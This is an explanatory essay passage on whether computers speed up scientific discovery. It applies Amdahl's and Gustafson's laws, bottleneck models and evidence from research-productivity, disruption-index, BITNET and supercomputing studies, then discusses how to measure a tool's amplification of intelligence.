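Yudkowsky's typewriter argument and the 1.4-fold limit on how much perfect algebra could have speeded up Einstein's work both rest on arithmetic that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Most people who argue about computers in science accept this law, but they disagree about how much of a scientist's work a computer speeds up and whether a faster machine changes what work the scientist does.

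### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes a time T without a tool, and the tool speeds up a share p of it by a factor of s. That share now takes pT/s, and the rest still takes (1 − p)T. Dividing the old time by the new one, T cancels, and the speed-up of the whole job is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For example, if a theorist takes ten weeks over a paper and spends three of them calculating, p is 0.3. A machine ten times as fast cuts the three weeks to one and a half working days. The paper then takes 7.3 weeks, a speed-up of 1.37. An infinitely fast machine would save only the remaining day and a half, leaving seven weeks and a speed-up of 10/7, or about 1.43. The first tenfold improvement therefore gives nearly all the benefit, even if machines later become billions of times faster.

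Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made this argument without an equation in a reply to engineers who wanted to build faster computers by linking many processors together (Amdahl 1967). About 40 per cent of the instructions computers carried out were "housekeeping", such as moving data around, and the machine seemed to have to do these one after another. He thought designers might halve that share but were unlikely to cut it to a third, so extra processors could make a computer at most five to seven times as fast. He also pointed out that if bottlenecks were easy to remove, somebody would already have removed them. The same is probably true of the parts of research that people still do by hand.

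### Licklider's diary

The ceiling depends on p, and Licklider is one of the few people who tried to measure it. He had found plenty of writing about invention but nothing like a factory's time-and-motion study, in which an observer records how a worker spends the day. So in the spring and summer of 1957 he did one on himself. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent more time finding information than digesting it, and hours plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious once he had finished them. He once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise, and each experimenter had measured the noise differently. He spent several hours calculating to put the results on one scale, and then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know.

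With p at 0.85, the maximum speedup is 1/0.15, or about 6.7. A tool that did all the preparation instantly would have made Licklider almost seven times as fast.

One man's diary is weak evidence for this. Licklider admitted that the sample was inadequate, and he hoped his own habits were untypical but feared they weren't. He cut the record short because keeping it was becoming his main activity. He was also a psychologist working with experimental data, so his days probably looked little like a theoretical physicist's. When p is large, a small error in it also changes the ceiling a lot. A share of 80 per cent gives a ceiling of 5 and a share of 90 per cent gives a ceiling of 10, and few people could time their own thinking precisely enough to tell the two apart.

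The 85 per cent also covers several kinds of work, and Licklider did not record how the hours were divided among them. A calculator doesn't help with finding journal articles. If calculating and plotting took half of those hours, p for a calculating machine would be about 0.43 and the ceiling about 1.7.

For theorists, p can only be guessed. Taking it as 27 months out of 96, or 0.28, gives the bound of 1.4 for general relativity, and taking it as 0.41 gives the more generous bound of 1.7. For special relativity, p was close to zero. For Hartree's desk-machine calculations of atoms, p might have been 0.9, which would allow a tenfold speed-up, but few people would call those calculations Einstein-style research. A theorist who mostly calculates is usually working out the consequences of laws someone else found.

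### A bigger problem in the same time

Licklider also noticed that his choice of what to attempt depended "to an embarrassingly great extent" on whether the clerical work was feasible. A faster tool would have changed what he worked on, and Amdahl's law can't capture that change because it compares how long the same job takes before and after a speedup.

In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, replied that hardly anyone outside academic research runs a problem of fixed size on machines of different power. People decide how long they are willing to wait. When they get a better machine, they keep the running time the same and make the problem bigger, for example by dividing the air around a wing into smaller cells.

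To get his formula, let p be the share of the time that the helped part takes on the new machine. In one hour, the person spends 1 − p of an hour on unhelped work and p of an hour on the rest. The old tool would have needed s times as long for the second part, so

scaled speed-up = (1 − p) + p × s

If p is 0.3 and s is 1,000, the hour contains 42 minutes of thinking and 18 minutes of machine calculation. The same work would take 42 minutes plus 18,000 minutes by the old method, or about 300 hours. The table compares the two formulas, with p at 0.3 in both.

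| Machine is faster by | Speed-up, same problem (Amdahl) | Speed-up, same time (Gustafson) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.43 | 301 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.43 | 300,001 |

Gustafson backed this up with results from his group at Sandia, which had a computer with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of the work in the group's programs could not be shared among the processors. For those percentages, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of between 110 and 200. By enlarging the problems, the group reached speed-ups of between 1,016 and 1,021 on calculations of stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow. According to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), national newspapers then suggested that Sandia had disproved a basic law of computing.

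Shi's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (1996) showed that the two laws are the same formula, with p measured on different machines. In the 300-hour example, calculation takes 30 per cent of the time on the new machine but 99.8 per cent by the old method. Putting 0.998 into Amdahl's law also gives about 300. So the disagreement is over which job people want done. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) makes the same point about computer users, some of whom have problems that never grow while others always want to run bigger ones.

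### Which formula fits research

Much of the dispute over computers in science is about which of these jobs to time. People who think calculation was never the hard part have a fixed problem in mind. Einstein needed one set of field equations for gravity, and a faster machine would not have made him want more. For that job, Amdahl's law is the right formula, and it gives an overall speedup factor between 1 and 2.

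People who think computers changed fundamental science are thinking of problems that grew. Physicists calculated the second correction to the electron's magnetism by hand and later used computers to calculate the fifth. Theorists once avoided nonlinear equations and later made a field out of them. Gustafson's formula therefore describes their work better than a formula that assumes a fixed problem. The speedups it gives can be in the thousands or millions without any contradiction between the two camps.

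But a scaled speed-up of 300 counts the time the new work would have taken by hand, which nobody would have spent, so it does not mean that science went 300 times faster. As with Benjamin Jones's example of a lifetime spent inverting one matrix, the figure treats an increase in what can be done as if it were time saved.

Gustafson's formula also assumes that the unhelped part stays the same size while the problem grows. He found this roughly true of his programs, where that part was things like loading the program. It is much less likely in research, where the unhelped part is thinking. MANIAC ran the vibrating chain in 1953, but nobody explained the result with solitons until 1965. If a problem a thousand times bigger also needs a thousand times as much thought, the speed-up drops from 300 back to 1.43.

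Something similar seems to be happening in mathematics. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that AI had made ideas very easy to generate, so the bottleneck had moved to checking them (The Decoder, *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*). According to OpenAI, Tao worries that AI can write a polished argument with a weak step hidden inside, which gives mathematicians more to check. He hopes that software such as Lean, which checks a proof line by line, will speed up that work too.

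### Ten times the computing

Gustafson's formula measures calculations, but people usually want something else, such as a better forecast. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, examined how much extra computing had improved results in five areas, using records from the 1950s for the oldest areas to about 2021. In each area, every tenfold increase in computing power came with roughly the same improvement as the one before.

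| Area | Improvement with ten times the computing | Share of the variation explained by computing |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Three-day weather forecasts | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale of accuracy | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more wells that strike oil or gas | 85% |

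Weather forecasting fits Gustafson's case. The American weather service has to publish on schedule, so its computers run for about as long as they always have, and faster machines let it use a finer grid. Halving the size of the grid cells in all three dimensions takes eight times the computing. Between 1972 and 2017 the average error in a three-day temperature forecast fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit to 3.0, a large improvement for anyone who needs to know about frost. But each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the error by only a third of a degree, so a machine a thousand times as powerful improves the forecast by one degree.

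Some of these figures are shaky. Thompson and his colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable computing figures for only five systems. They had planned to study four oil companies but ended up with one, and they had to remove a strong downward trend that arose because the easy places to drill run out.

The programs were also improving as the machines got faster, so it is hard to separate the two effects. A modern chess program could have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov on a desktop computer from 1994, years before IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat him. Thompson and colleagues defend their causal interpretation by pointing to tests that engineers run, such as giving a weather model two hours of computing time instead of one to see how much the forecast improves.

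Whether the gains look small also depends on the scale. Tenfold computing adds 242 points to a chess rating, and describing this as making the odds of winning about four times as good sounds much better than calling it "linear". Fundamental theory has no agreed scale. Unlike the work in all five areas, finding a new basic concept has no clear measure of success that a computer can work towards.

### The weakest task

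Economists have a version of Amdahl's law for a whole laboratory or field. In Benjamin Jones's model, how much machines speed up research depends on the share of research tasks they can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. When bottlenecks are strong, good work on one task can't make up for poor work on another.

Jones treats the rate of progress as an average of the output on all the tasks, and the kind of average depends on how strong the bottlenecks are. He prefers averages that stay close to the smaller numbers, because a rocket with a thousand good parts and no engine will not fly, as he says in a talk transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026). In an ordinary average, one huge number pulls up the result however small the others are. He mostly uses the harmonic mean, which is the number of items divided by the sum of their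 reciprocals. The harmonic mean of one and infinity is two. Amdahl's law is also a harmonic mean.

Suppose a laboratory has three equally important tasks. People do two, a machine does the third, and the laboratory spends a third of its budget on each. If output on every task is 1, the model gives a rate of progress of 3/(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.

If the machine becomes infinitely productive, the reciprocal of its output falls to zero and the rate rises to 3/(1 + 1 + 0) = 1.5, which is Amdahl's ceiling for p = 1/3. But the laboratory no longer needs to spend anything on the machine's task, so it can move that money to the other two. Output on each of them then rises to 1.5, and the rate becomes 3/(1/1.5 + 1/1.5) = 2.25, slightly more than double the original pace. Jones gets the same figure for research in general, where he puts the machines' share of spending at about a third.

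Some research machines, such as particle accelerators, are not computers, and even infinite intelligence would not improve them. If AI could do only half of the tasks that machines do now, infinite productivity at those tasks would make progress 1.44 times as fast. Taking over more of the researchers' tasks helps far more than getting better at tasks machines already do. Infinitely productive machines that also took over a quarter of researchers' current tasks could make progress up to 4 times as fast, or up to 225 times as fast if they took over nine-tenths. A calculator does one narrow task extremely well, which in this model helps less than taking over more tasks.

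The result depends heavily on how strong the bottlenecks are. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated this for hundreds of scientific and technical fields in 2019. They found bottlenecks in all of them, and the harmonic mean fitted the median field well. But their estimates come from how members of research teams combine, so applying them here assumes that machines and people combine in the same way.

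Jones also gives historical evidence. Telescopes and microscopes improved human eyesight almost without limit, yet astronomers still don't know what dark matter is. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development"* (2025), the economist Bronwyn Hall looked at particle physics, where computers transformed several key tasks but people still do a large share of the work. As Jones reports the argument, one reason may be that new tools create new tasks for people.

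### Experiments that take their own time

Some bottlenecks in research have nothing to do with thinking. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. In *Thinkism* (2008), he argued that this belief is wrong because experiments take time. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and nobody could work out how the body ages just by reading everything biologists have published. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations don't remove the need for experiments, because they have to be checked against the real thing. Kelly accepted that computers had already speeded up science and expected a superhuman AI to speed it up further, but not to produce instant discoveries.

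In Amdahl's terms, Kelly was saying that experiments belong to the part no thinking tool can speed up, and that this part is large. The electroweak theory fits this view, because experimenters found the particles it predicted sixteen years after Weinberg proposed it, and Schoonschip could shorten only the calculations in between.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, gives four ways round the problem: run experiments faster, run them more efficiently, run many at once, or choose better ones to begin with. A cleverer scientist might learn from ten experiments what another needs a thousand to learn. It also argues that people often have all the facts long before they draw the conclusion. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had what they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Such examples are easier to pick out afterwards, though, and they don't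 show how many of today's problems could be solved with facts we already have.

General relativity is the best example in support of the reply. Einstein built it on facts that physicists already had, chiefly that all bodies fall at the same rate. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky argues that any correct guess must rest on evidence the guesser already has. One bit of evidence rules out half the possibilities, so picking one theory out of a million takes about twenty bits. Nineteen bits would leave two candidates, and a hunch could pick the right one only by luck. Since Einstein found the right equations, he must already have had enough evidence to single them out.

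The argument is sound, but Einstein took eight years even with enough evidence, and a new observation might have helped him sooner. In 1911 he calculated that the Sun should bend passing starlight by a little over 0.8 seconds of arc, and the Entwurf theory gave the same value. The correct figure is twice that, because the curvature of space, which Einstein had wrongly ruled out, adds an equal amount. Erwin Freundlich went to Crimea to measure the bending during the total eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians interned him before he could take photographs. A clear result would have contradicted the Entwurf theory more than a year before Einstein gave it up. Astronomers could see stars that close to the Sun only during a total eclipse, and they did not get a usable measurement until May 1919.

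## What the record of science since 1945 shows

Amdahl's law predicts how much a tool should help with a particular job. We can also judge computers by whether scientists as a whole have produced more since 1945, and whether the pace picked up after computers arrived. On most measures it did not. Scientists publish far more papers than they used to, but mainly because there are far more scientists. In *Science is getting harder*, Clancy reports that the number of papers per author stayed at around two for a century and rose only in recent decades. Measures of how much the papers achieve have mostly stayed flat or fallen.

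### Progress per researcher

Research productivity is the rate of progress in a field divided by the number of researchers working on it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2017) measured it for computer chips, crops, medicine and a large sample of American companies, and found that it fell almost everywhere they looked.

Bloom and colleagues' best example is Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density about every two years, or growth of 35 per cent a year, for nearly half a century. In the published version of their paper (2020), they estimate that keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 6.8 per cent a year. It fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85 per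 cent of the companies they studied.

Chip designers had better computers than almost anyone, yet each doubling took more people than the last.

Bloom and colleagues found that research effort in the American economy as a whole rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth nearly halved, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. A later study found the same pattern outside the United States, according to the blog Nintil.

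Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of highly educated workers, so a laboratory that buys an expensive computer appears to have hired people. Their economy-wide figure also includes spending on software, music, books and films. Better accounting would change the factor of 41, but probably could not turn such a large fall in research productivity into a rise.

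The choice of unit matters much more. Bloom and colleagues count a doubling as the same amount of progress whether the chip goes from one thousand transistors to two thousand or from one billion to two billion. Doubling every two years for forty years multiplies density about 1.05 million times. If they had counted transistors added, each researcher's yearly contribution would have risen about 58,000-fold (1.05 million divided by 18) over the period instead of falling 18-fold. Economists have good reason to prefer doublings, because steady economic growth means growth by a constant percentage. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their work would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

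Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, argues that ideas being harder to find is only one possible explanation for the observed decline in growth per researcher. Badly run universities and funding agencies might be another, and some people blame the companies that turn discoveries into products. None of the case studies covers fundamental theory.

### How physicists rank their prizes

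Counting Nobel Prizes would not reveal a speed-up, because the committees award at most one prize a year in each field, no matter how many discoveries are made. In 2018, Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen instead showed scientists randomly chosen pairs of prize-winning discoveries in their own field and asked which was more important. The physics judges were 93 physicists from leading departments, according to UnHerd. Each decade's score is the chance that a discovery from that decade would be judged more important than one from another decade.

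The physicists gave their highest ratings to the 1910s through the 1930s, when quantum theory was developed, and saw a broad decline afterwards. Chemists and life scientists rated the second half of the century above the first, but their ratings showed no clear trend within the second half. Clancy considers even constant quality a poor result, because the number of scientists grew so much between 1950 and 1980 and the best discovery from a larger pool should be better.

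By Nordhaus's medians, machines became nearly 90,000 times as fast between the 1940s and the 1980s. Physicists rate those decades below the ones before, which would be odd if computing power set the pace of fundamental physics.

But the survey is weak evidence about computer-made concepts, because most of them never won the prizes it covered. Lorenz, Feigenbaum, Zabusky and Kruskal never won a Nobel Prize, so the survey included neither chaos nor solitons. It also left out relativity, since Einstein's prize was for his law of the photoelectric effect. The judges may also have favoured the discoveries that fill their textbooks, and older discoveries have had longer to prove useful. The 1920s may have been a lucky decade, with an unusually rich theory waiting to be found.

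The physics ranking also stops at the end of the 1980s, before most physicists had a fast computer on their desk. Collison and Nielsen, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), explain that the Nobel committee had lately preferred work from the 1970s and 1980s, so too few prizes had gone to later work to judge it.

They read this shortage of prizes for recent work as a bad sign in itself. Until the 1970s, about 90 per cent of the papers behind each year's science prizes were less than twenty years old, but by 2015 only about half were. According to an analysis in Physics Today, the delay between discovery and prize has grown roughly exponentially in all three science fields. Either recent work is weaker, or the committees have a long queue of deserving older scientists to honour while those scientists are alive. Clancy doubts that the queue explains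 everything, because the committees still move quickly when they are impressed. The 2020 chemistry prize went to gene-editing work that was less than ten years old.

Computers might have let scientists study more subjects without making any one discovery more important. Staša Milojević, who studies patterns in scientific publishing, counted how many different topics appear in every 10,000 drawn from the titles of papers. The number rose for most of the twentieth century. Since the 1970s, while computers spread to every laboratory, it has gradually levelled off and then fallen slightly. However, titles are a crude guide to a paper's contents, and a field can learn a great deal about a topic without renaming it.

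### Whether papers have become less disruptive

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that scientific papers had become much less likely to break with earlier work. They used the CD index, short for consolidation and disruption, which scores a paper by how later papers cite it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, give the formula, which in simpler letters is

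CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but nothing in its reference list. B is the number that cite both the paper and something in its list, and R is the number that cite something in the list but not the paper. If F is 10, B is 4 and R is 6 in the five years after publication, the score is (10 − 4)/(10 + 4 + 6), or 0.3. A score of 1 means that all the later papers counted cite the paper and nothing in its list, and a score of −1 means that they all cite both.

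Park's team scored 45 million papers. The average score fell by around 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010, according to Curry and Waltman's summary in *Disruption eruption* (2026). In the physical sciences it fell from 0.36 to zero.

Holst and his colleagues found that if a database lists no references for a paper, B and R must be zero, so the paper scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it. A fault in the plotting software had left 972,161 papers with that score out of the 2023 charts, though they still counted in the averages. Holst's team checked the originals of 100 papers with no recorded references in another database, and 93 did have references. Missing references are more common in older records, which makes old science look more disruptive than it was. When the team left out everything with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers but only shrank for patents.

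Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the faulty records were mostly in the critics' database. Of the 100 papers that Holst's team checked, 48 were also in the database used in 2023, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. A fifth of the critics' sample was not research. These items included obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*, none of which cites anything.

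They then repeated the analysis with the critics' data, excluding papers without references. The average paper still dropped by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. By the same measure, the age of cited papers changed by 13.2 points and the size of research teams grew by 28.0. With the critics' statistical model and the original data, the score fell by 0.082, which is close to the gap of about 0.09 between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize.

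*Nature* published both sides on 12 August 2026, nearly three years after the critics first wrote in. In their title, the critics now claim only that data errors "can partially drive" the decline. In a statement from their university, VUB in Brussels, Vincent Ginis said that correcting the errors removes almost all of the decline, but that nobody can conclude from this that science is becoming more groundbreaking. In a statement from INSEAD, the business school where Park works, Funk said the interesting question was now why disruptiveness is declining, not whether it is.

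The dispute is hard to settle partly because the original database is not open to everyone. According to The Economist, Holst says his team reconstructed how Park used it, and Funk says they did so improperly. Curry and Waltman declined to take a side, and Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, still considered the dispute unresolved in late October, with signs of a possible compromise. The two sides' figures are compatible with a real decline much smaller than 90 per cent.

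Modern papers also have longer reference lists, which lowers their scores on the index because a later paper is more likely to cite something on the list by chance. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) call this citation inflation, and after allowing for it they found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Park and colleagues answer that others have corrected for inflation and still found a decline. Computers may contribute to the inflation, because online databases make old papers easier to find and cite, so a tool that helps researchers could lower their scores.

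The index also does not reliably pick out great discoveries. In November 1974 two teams announced the same new particle, which did not fit the accepted theory of three kinds of quark, and their papers cited each other. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption* that these mutual citations moved both papers from the top few per cent of the ranking to the bottom one per cent. The formula also automatically gives a perfect score to any paper that cites no others, while the critics' rule removes such papers from the data. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity is one of these, and Park and colleagues say the same of the 1935 paper on quantum entanglement that he wrote with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen.

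A decline could also have causes unrelated to tools. Haochuan Cui and colleagues followed 12.5 million scientists and found that they produce less disruptive work as they age, according to Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative*. Scientists in rich countries have been getting older on average. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject both the study and the disruption index it relies on.

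Although the average disruptiveness of papers and patents has fallen, the absolute number of disruptive works has stayed about constant, as Science Media Centre Spain (2023) noted when the 2023 study appeared. Among patents, Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, found that the number of highly disruptive ones had risen since 1980, especially in information technology. In industry, Bloom and colleagues also found a growing number of scientists producing a constant number of breakthroughs.

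### The tools behind great discoveries

*Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) examines what discoverers used rather than how fast discoveries came. It classifies 761 major discoveries, made up of all 533 that won a Nobel Prize up to 2022 and 228 more from seven textbooks that rank great scientists. Statistical methods played a part in 62 per cent of the 761 discoveries. The ten kinds of method and instrument most common in the Nobel discoveries include spectrometers, centrifuges, lasers and particle accelerators, but not computers.

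Krauss mentions computers as an example of an advanced instrument but doesn't give their share, by period or by field. *Discovery tools* (Krauss 2026) lists the ten inventions that led to the most later prizes, at least four each, and no computer is among them. Seven of the ten date from before 1945, including modern statistics, which Ronald Fisher developed in the 1920s with little more than a cheap calculator.

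These lists probably understate the importance of computers. An invention from 1912 has had much longer to lead to prizes than one from the 1950s. Work credited to another tool may also have depended on a computer. X-ray diffraction is on the list, and John Kendrew won the 1962 chemistry prize for using it to find the structure of a protein. But he needed EDSAC, the machine Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer used, to turn the X-ray patterns into a map of the molecule.

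A full count of computer use would still not measure a speed-up. Without a computer, a scientist might have made the same discovery a month later, or might never have made it. Nearly all scientists now use computers, so the share of recent discoveries made with them would approach 100 per cent even if the machines made no difference. Krauss writes that high-powered computing accelerates discovery, but does not measure by how much.

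Only 6 per cent of the 761 discoveries, about 46, came from theory alone, without observation or experiment. One is Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes. For Einstein-style research, that 6 per cent may be the most useful number in the data.

### When a network reached the campuses

Totals mix the effect of a tool with everything else that changed at the same time. Comparing scientists who already have a tool with those who don't yet have it, in the same year, avoids this problem. BITNET, an early computer network that carried electronic mail between universities, allows such a comparison. It started with the City University of New York and Yale in 1981. Nearly all of the top 25 research universities had it within about five years, but only half of those ranked below 50 had it by 1990.

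Ding, Levin and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns*, followed 3,771 American life scientists at 430 institutions from 1969 to 1993. For each year they compared the output of scientists whose campus had joined the early computer network BITNET at least a year earlier with that of the rest, allowing for experience, past publications, field and other differences. On average, BITNET made no significant difference to the number of papers a scientist published, though it did for some groups.

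| Group | Change in papers per year with BITNET |
|---|---|
| All scientists | None significant |
| Women | +13% |
| 9 to 14 years after the doctorate | About +16% |
| Universities ranked 26 to 50 | +17% |
| Universities ranked below 50 | +6% |
| Top 25 universities | None |

Scientists at the top 25 universities didn't write more papers, but their papers appeared in journals whose average impact, a measure based on citations, was 11 per cent higher. Average journal impact rose by the same amount for scientists in the first four years after their doctorate. Women wrote more papers and had more co-authors, but they didn't publish in better journals.

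The version published in 2010, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*, covers 3,114 scientists at 314 institutions and reports a positive effect on average. That effect depends on the sample, so it is not very secure. The finding that women and scientists outside the elite universities gained more is more trustworthy because it appears in both versions.

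Ding and her colleagues explain this by what people lacked beforehand. A biologist at a leading university could ask an expert down the corridor, while one at a small college could not. Einstein, who could consult Grossmann and Besso, was more like the biologist at the leading university.

This is the best-designed evidence on computers and scientists in general, but it has limits. The data show when a campus joined BITNET, but not whether a given scientist used it. Universities that joined early may also have been improving in other ways. Checking so many groups makes it more likely that one or two of the gains are flukes. Most importantly, BITNET helped people write to each other rather than calculate, and the outcome measured was papers, most of which are nothing like relativity. Even the largest gain means producing papers only 1.17 times as fast.

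### Access to supercomputers

Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, come closer to testing the effect of calculation. They collected more than five million papers from 2000 to 2024 that mention AI methods, and about 228,000 that acknowledge a supercomputing centre. About 25,000 papers are in both groups. They called a paper novel if it introduced a term that at least five later papers used within five years.

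After adjustment for factors such as the authors' past citations and their university's prestige, the estimated chance that a paper was novel was about 5 per cent if it used neither AI nor a supercomputer, 7 to 8 per cent if it used one of them and 16 per cent if it used both. Papers that used both were also more likely to be among the most cited in their field. In biochemistry and genetics, 5 per cent of them were in the top 1 per cent by citations.

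Bianchini and colleagues say that this is a correlation, and that abler researchers and richer institutions may have adopted the tools first. Researchers also usually have to compete for supercomputer time, so a panel may already have picked the most promising projects. Unlike BITNET, the machines did not arrive on a known date that would let anyone compare similar scientists with and without them. A new term is also a weak sign of a new concept, since the name of a software package could count as a new term.

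By their count, just under 1 per cent of all scientific papers in 2024 acknowledged a supercomputing centre, six times the share in 2015. When they checked the method at two universities, it caught between 62 and 70 per cent of the papers that had used a supercomputer, so the true share is higher but still small. Faster supercomputers can hardly have transformed the average paper when so few papers used one.

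### Gains that totals would hide

If tools double what each researcher gets done, but new ideas take four times as much work to find, research productivity halves. Without the tools it would have fallen to a quarter of its original level, so the overall decline doesn't show that the tools failed.

Measured productivity is the gain from tools divided by the increase in the effort needed to find new ideas. The totals give only this ratio, not the two quantities separately. Every row of the next table fits the 18-fold fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found for chips.

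| Gain from tools | Rise in the cost of a doubling | Measured productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gain) | 18 | 1/18 |
| 2 | 36 | 1/18 |
| 10 | 180 | 1/18 |
| 100 | 1,800 | 1/18 |

There are two good reasons to think that ideas are getting harder to find, and Ritter calls them the main ones. Researchers tend to solve the easy problems first, and as knowledge accumulates, newcomers need longer to learn what is already known. Tools may add to the difficulty. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity fell so fast in chips partly because research there expanded so fast and used up the available ideas. Faster calculation would also use them up sooner, so a tool could bring discoveries forward and make the later record look worse.

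The reasoning also has a weakness, because it can be made to fit any result. Someone who believes that computers made chip researchers a million times as productive can suppose that each doubling came to require 18 million times as much work. So the totals do not rule out a large hidden gain, but they are not evidence for one. Any limit on the gain has to come from other evidence. For example, if chip designers spent their time as Licklider did, Amdahl's law would cap the gain at 6.7, and the work required for a doubling would have risen at most 120-fold.

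The timing is also weak evidence that computers speeded up research. The economy-wide figures of Bloom and colleagues imply that research productivity fell by a factor of about 4.7 between the 1960s and the 1980s, but only 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s, when desktop computers and the Web spread. Computers may have slowed the fall, but productivity on this measure depends mostly on how fast research spending rises, and they attribute the whole of the later fall to rising effort. Growth also recovered in the 1990s, but part of the reason may be that shops and offices bought computers, which doesn't show that discoveries came faster.

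Adding up individual gains would not give the total gain. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes a 2026 study of 41 million papers in which scientists who adopted AI tools published three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics scientists collectively studied shrank by nearly 5 per cent. The adopters may have been more productive to begin with. But if the finding holds, a tool can speed up each person's work while leading many of them to work on the same questions.

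### Evidence that could separate the two

Measuring the gain from a tool requires holding the difficulty of the problems constant. The BITNET study does this, because biologists with and without the network in 1985 faced the same state of biology. An experiment that gives the same task to people with and without a tool would do it too. Researchers could also have people use the tool to redo old work whose duration is on record, such as Einstein's calculation of Mercury's orbit, though a modern physicist who knows that the answer is 43 arcseconds per century has an unfair advantage.

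Almost none of the evidence concerns theorists. Ding and colleagues studied life scientists, and the earlier work they review covers oceanographers, chemists, electrical engineers and economists, among others. A similar study of theoretical physics could use the dates when departments acquired computer algebra programs such as Schoonschip. It could show whether theorists then published more or longer calculations, but it could hardly show whether they found more new concepts, because these are so rare.

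Purely theoretical discoveries are so rare that a modest speed-up would be hard to detect. According to Krauss, they make up about 5 per cent of the 533 Nobel discoveries, or about 27 in 121 years. If computers had made them come 1.4 times as fast in the second half of that period as in the first, the same factor as the limit for Einstein's algebra slip, one would expect about 11 in the first half and 16 in the second. But if computers had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, more than 40 per cent of the time.

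## How to measure how far a tool amplifies a mind

The usual measure of intelligence is the intelligence quotient, or IQ. Ratios have no meaning on that scale, so IQ can't be used to show that computers have made scientists two or ten times as intelligent, as people sometimes say.

Psychologists build an IQ scale by testing a large sample of people, ranking the results and converting each rank into a number. They choose the numbers so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. An IQ of 130 therefore means that someone did better than about 98 per cent of the population, not that they have 1.3 times as much of anything as the average person.

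The average and spread of IQ scores are conventions. If psychologists had chosen an average of 500 and a spread of 100, a person with an IQ of 200 would score 1,167, which is 2.33 times the average instead of twice. Similarly, water at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as water at 10, because zero only marks the point where water freezes.

There are also too few people for very high IQs to correspond to a rank. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would reach 200, and only about 8 billion people are alive. Ashby printed a chart of adult scores with none above 200, just before he offered brain-workers an IQ of a million, which corresponds to no rank.

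An amplification factor therefore has to compare what people produce with a tool and without it, such as hours taken or problems solved.

### Ashby's bits

Ashby had a better measure in the same paper. He thought that solving a problem always comes down to selecting the right option from a set of possibilities. A child who doodles at random could write a correct equation by accident. If the equation has 13 symbols, each drawn from 50 signs, the child has picked one string out of 50¹³, or roughly 2⁷³. But the child would write a false equation just as readily. A child who learns mathematics produces less but selects better, because she stops writing the false equations.

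The unit of selection is the bit, a choice between two equally likely options. Selecting one option from about a million takes 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Unlike IQ, this scale has a true zero, which is choosing at random. So "twice as intelligent" could mean something here, but it would be a huge change, because someone who went from 20 bits to 40 could find the right option among about a trillion instead of a million.

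Ashby also used bits to define amplification, as the amount of selection a person sets off divided by the amount they do themselves. Suppose a man chooses between two plumbers, which is a one-bit choice. His secretary then finds the chosen plumber's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a 15.6-bit choice, so the amplification is 15.6. Ashby also gave the example of a water bath whose temperature must be corrected up or down 100 times a day, which comes to 36,500 bits a year. If designing a thermostat to do this takes 1,000 bits, the designer gets an amplification of about 36 over a year.

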